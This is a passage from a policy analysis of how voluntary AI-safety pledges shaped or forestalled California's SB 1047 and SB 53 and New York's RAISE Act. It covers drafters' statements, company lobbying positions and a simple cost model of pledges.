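|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Write, publish and comply with one |
| Thresholds | Say when a severe risk would be intolerable | Describe how the company sets and checks thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards | Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds | Describe them, and how the company reviews them before release |
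| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the thresholds | No equivalent |
| Outsiders | Explain how, if at all, they help assess risks | Describe their role, and report it for each new model |
| Responsibility within the company | Assign roles and resources | Describe internal governance |
| Changes to the approach | Publish them with reasons | Publish them with a justification within 30 days |
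| Confidential information | May withhold it if disclosure would do disproportionate harm | May redact it, but must describe and justify the redactions |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks but doesn't set the level of risk at which they must stop. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain level of risk and then releases one, California can fine it. The company can avoid the fine by changing the framework first and publishing its reasons. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, just as the approaching audits did for platforms that had signed the EU's disinformation code.

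In Abbott and Snidal's terms, SB 53 made the promises much more binding but not much more precise. It still leaves each company to write its own standard, as the Seoul pledge did. Keeping that feature would have been very convenient for a company that wanted to influence the law's form.

### What the drafters said about the pledges

The drafters' own statements are better evidence that the pledge influenced the law than similar wording is, because people working on the same problem can arrive at similar rules. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. This is the stepping-stone argument, in which both the pledge's successes and its failures are reasons for a law.

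Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, made the connection more directly. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from his office, states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made them. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described it in almost the same words. The press release also quotes praise from Bruce Reed, who had helped negotiate the 2023 pledge at the White House and was by then at Common Sense Media, a child-safety group.

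These statements don't name the Seoul pledge, and they had a political purpose, since a bill sounds less threatening if it only asks companies to do what they have promised. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the co-sponsors told legislators that the bill's demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

Other documents had at least as much influence as the pledges. In a July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the report of an expert group Newsom had set up. The group recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", which could have led to compulsory disclosure without any pledge. The pledges probably helped most by making safety frameworks common enough for legislators to treat them as normal practice.

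### The stricter bills that failed or shrank

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a closer counterpart to the Seoul pledge's promise to stop. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required developers to get outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeated violations.

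In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said that this bill, too, codified commitments that the largest companies had "already voluntarily made". But he had introduced it three months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledge can't have been the source of its ban. An earlier press release from his office cites developers' voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order as background.

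Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whatever they were used for, and lacked a basis in evidence. In the long passage quoted by the Assembly committee, he says that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors must face enforceable consequences, which is nearly the opposite of saying that companies' pledges made the bill unnecessary. The pledges may still have made the veto politically easier, but the reasons he gave don't show that.

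SB 53 began as a milder bill, and legislators then weakened it further. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes they made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and granted confidentiality to companies' assessments of models used only internally.

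The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The July version covered any theft of a model's weights, but the final law covers theft only if it leads to death or injury, even though securing those weights was one of the main promises in both the White House and Seoul pledges. At least one change went against the companies, as the threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

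New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed catastrophic risks, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone* (2025). That version would have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

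MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that text from California's SB 53 replaced much of the original bill. The final version drops the ban on release, lowers the fines, and has no outside audits or whistleblower protections, but it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Davis Polk, the law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, as SB 53 does. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

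California and New York both require companies to publish a framework, but neither has enacted a ban like the one signatories accepted in Seoul for extreme cases. Companies could more easily accept a promise to stop when they decided for themselves whether an extreme case had arisen.

### What companies did when legislators proposed binding rules

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the risk assessments in SB 1047 broadly in line with procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Yet OpenAI, a signatory, opposed the bill and argued that Congress should deal with the matter. Senator Scott Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter didn't criticise a single provision and that the company had "repeatedly committed" to such assessments.

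A company can sincerely support safety tests and still prefer one federal law to many state laws. But no comparable bill was close to passing in Congress, so leaving the matter to Congress kept the promise voluntary for the time being. Google and Meta also objected to SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed the Seoul pledge, supported the bill, according to CalMatters (2024).

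Anthropic supported SB 53 much more clearly. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It argued that without the law, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The careful developer in the example above reasons the same way. Anthropic also welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted the law to keep start-ups out of the market.

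However, the audit requirements had already been removed from the bill when Anthropic supported it. The letter also criticises the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That could reflect an attempt to shape the law, or a belief that the aim was right but detailed rules would soon be out of date.

In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let voluntary commitments replace state duties, by treating a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 has a much narrower provision, which lets California accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict.

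Google, Meta and OpenAI don't appear under their own names in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53. Some of the opposition came from trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, though members may not share all of an association's views.

That association, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted SB 53 to cover small developers of powerful models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They may have been sincerely concerned about risk, or they may have wanted to burden smaller rivals or weaken support for the bill, since a wider law would have had more opponents. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which suggests they wanted to reduce the burden on their own members too.

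| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal override of state laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious approval | Supported | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept other commitments instead | Asked for relief from state bills |
| Google | Objected | Not on the committee's lists | Asked for an override; lobbied for the ten-year ban |
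| Meta | Objected | Not on the committee's lists | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, after she had secured the amendments, though both still wanted a federal law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it probably supported the RAISE Act because the amendments had brought the text close to a California law it already had to obey.

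Reliable figures for lobbying on the individual bills are scarce. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors claimed that large technology companies had spent "millions" opposing the bill, but the sponsors had an obvious interest in emphasising the opposition. Campaign funding is better known. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

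These donations show which side the donors were on more clearly than a general call for regulation does. But Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI is not responsible for how he spends it. Election spending also concerns future laws as a whole, so it can't show what a donor thought of any particular clause in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Voluntary promises in exchange for federal override

The most direct evidence that a company saw voluntary cooperation as an alternative to law comes from OpenAI's proposals to the White House in March 2025. Biden's order was no longer in force, but state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information and access with the federal government and in return get relief from those state bills through a federal override. OpenAI described this exchange itself, so outsiders don't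 have to infer it from when a company signed a pledge.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against the ban in the *New York Times*, and the sponsors of the RAISE Act opposed it. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July.

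President Trump then tried to limit state laws through an executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed federal agencies to challenge those that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face such a challenge from the Justice Department. Congress had still not passed a law overriding state laws when six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026.

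A company that supports overriding state laws only as part of a binding federal law may simply want one set of rules, so support for an override doesn't by itself show that a company wants to avoid regulation. A company that would accept a voluntary pledge in place of the state laws, however, is asking for less law overall. The ten-year ban would have suspended many state rules without replacing them with a federal safety law, so lobbying for it is stronger evidence of trying to forestall regulation than a general preference for national standards is.

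### How a pledge can forestall one law and prepare another

The forestalling and stepping-stone views can both be true, because they can be about different laws. Suppose a strict law would cost a company 100, while a mild law based on a pledge would cost it 30. Signing the pledge costs 5 and makes the strict law much less likely, but it also gives legislators a text for the mild one.

| | Chance of the strict law | Chance of the mild law | Chance of no law | Average cost to the company |
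|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60 |
| Pledge | 10% | 70% | 20% | 36 |

The pledge raises the chance of some law from 60% to 80%, as the stepping-stone view predicts. It also saves the company 24 on average by making the strict law less likely. A company could sign for this saving without wanting any law, and later support the mild law because the likely alternative was a strict one.

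California's experience looks like this example, since a strict bill, SB 1047, failed and a mild law, SB 53, followed. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 doesn't seem to have depended on the pledges, though they may have helped shape SB 53.

A pledge can also delay a law and still influence it later. Legislators may wait to see whether companies keep their promises, and the companies' record in the meantime can become the case for a law, as it did in the findings of SB 53. A company that signs to gain time risks having legislators use its promise against it, as Wiener did with OpenAI's. The risk is smaller if the company writes its own framework, since a law based on the pledge may then let it keep doing so.

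Legislators who have already passed laws may still want pledges. On 3 September 2026 five legislators from California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener, Bores and Gounardes, asked AI developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks (*Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Senator Andrew Gounardes's office, 2026). They wanted the companies to act at once, while governments caught up. Wiener added in his own release that the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

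The White House accord that followed less than four weeks later set no limit on the pace of development. Its minimum standards for internal controls are due in January 2027, the month New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Companies that signed the accord to forestall regulation will have reason to argue that those standards justify overriding the state law. Those that want binding rules can ask Congress to enact the standards, as Senator Mark Warner tried to do with his own bill on the day of the signing.
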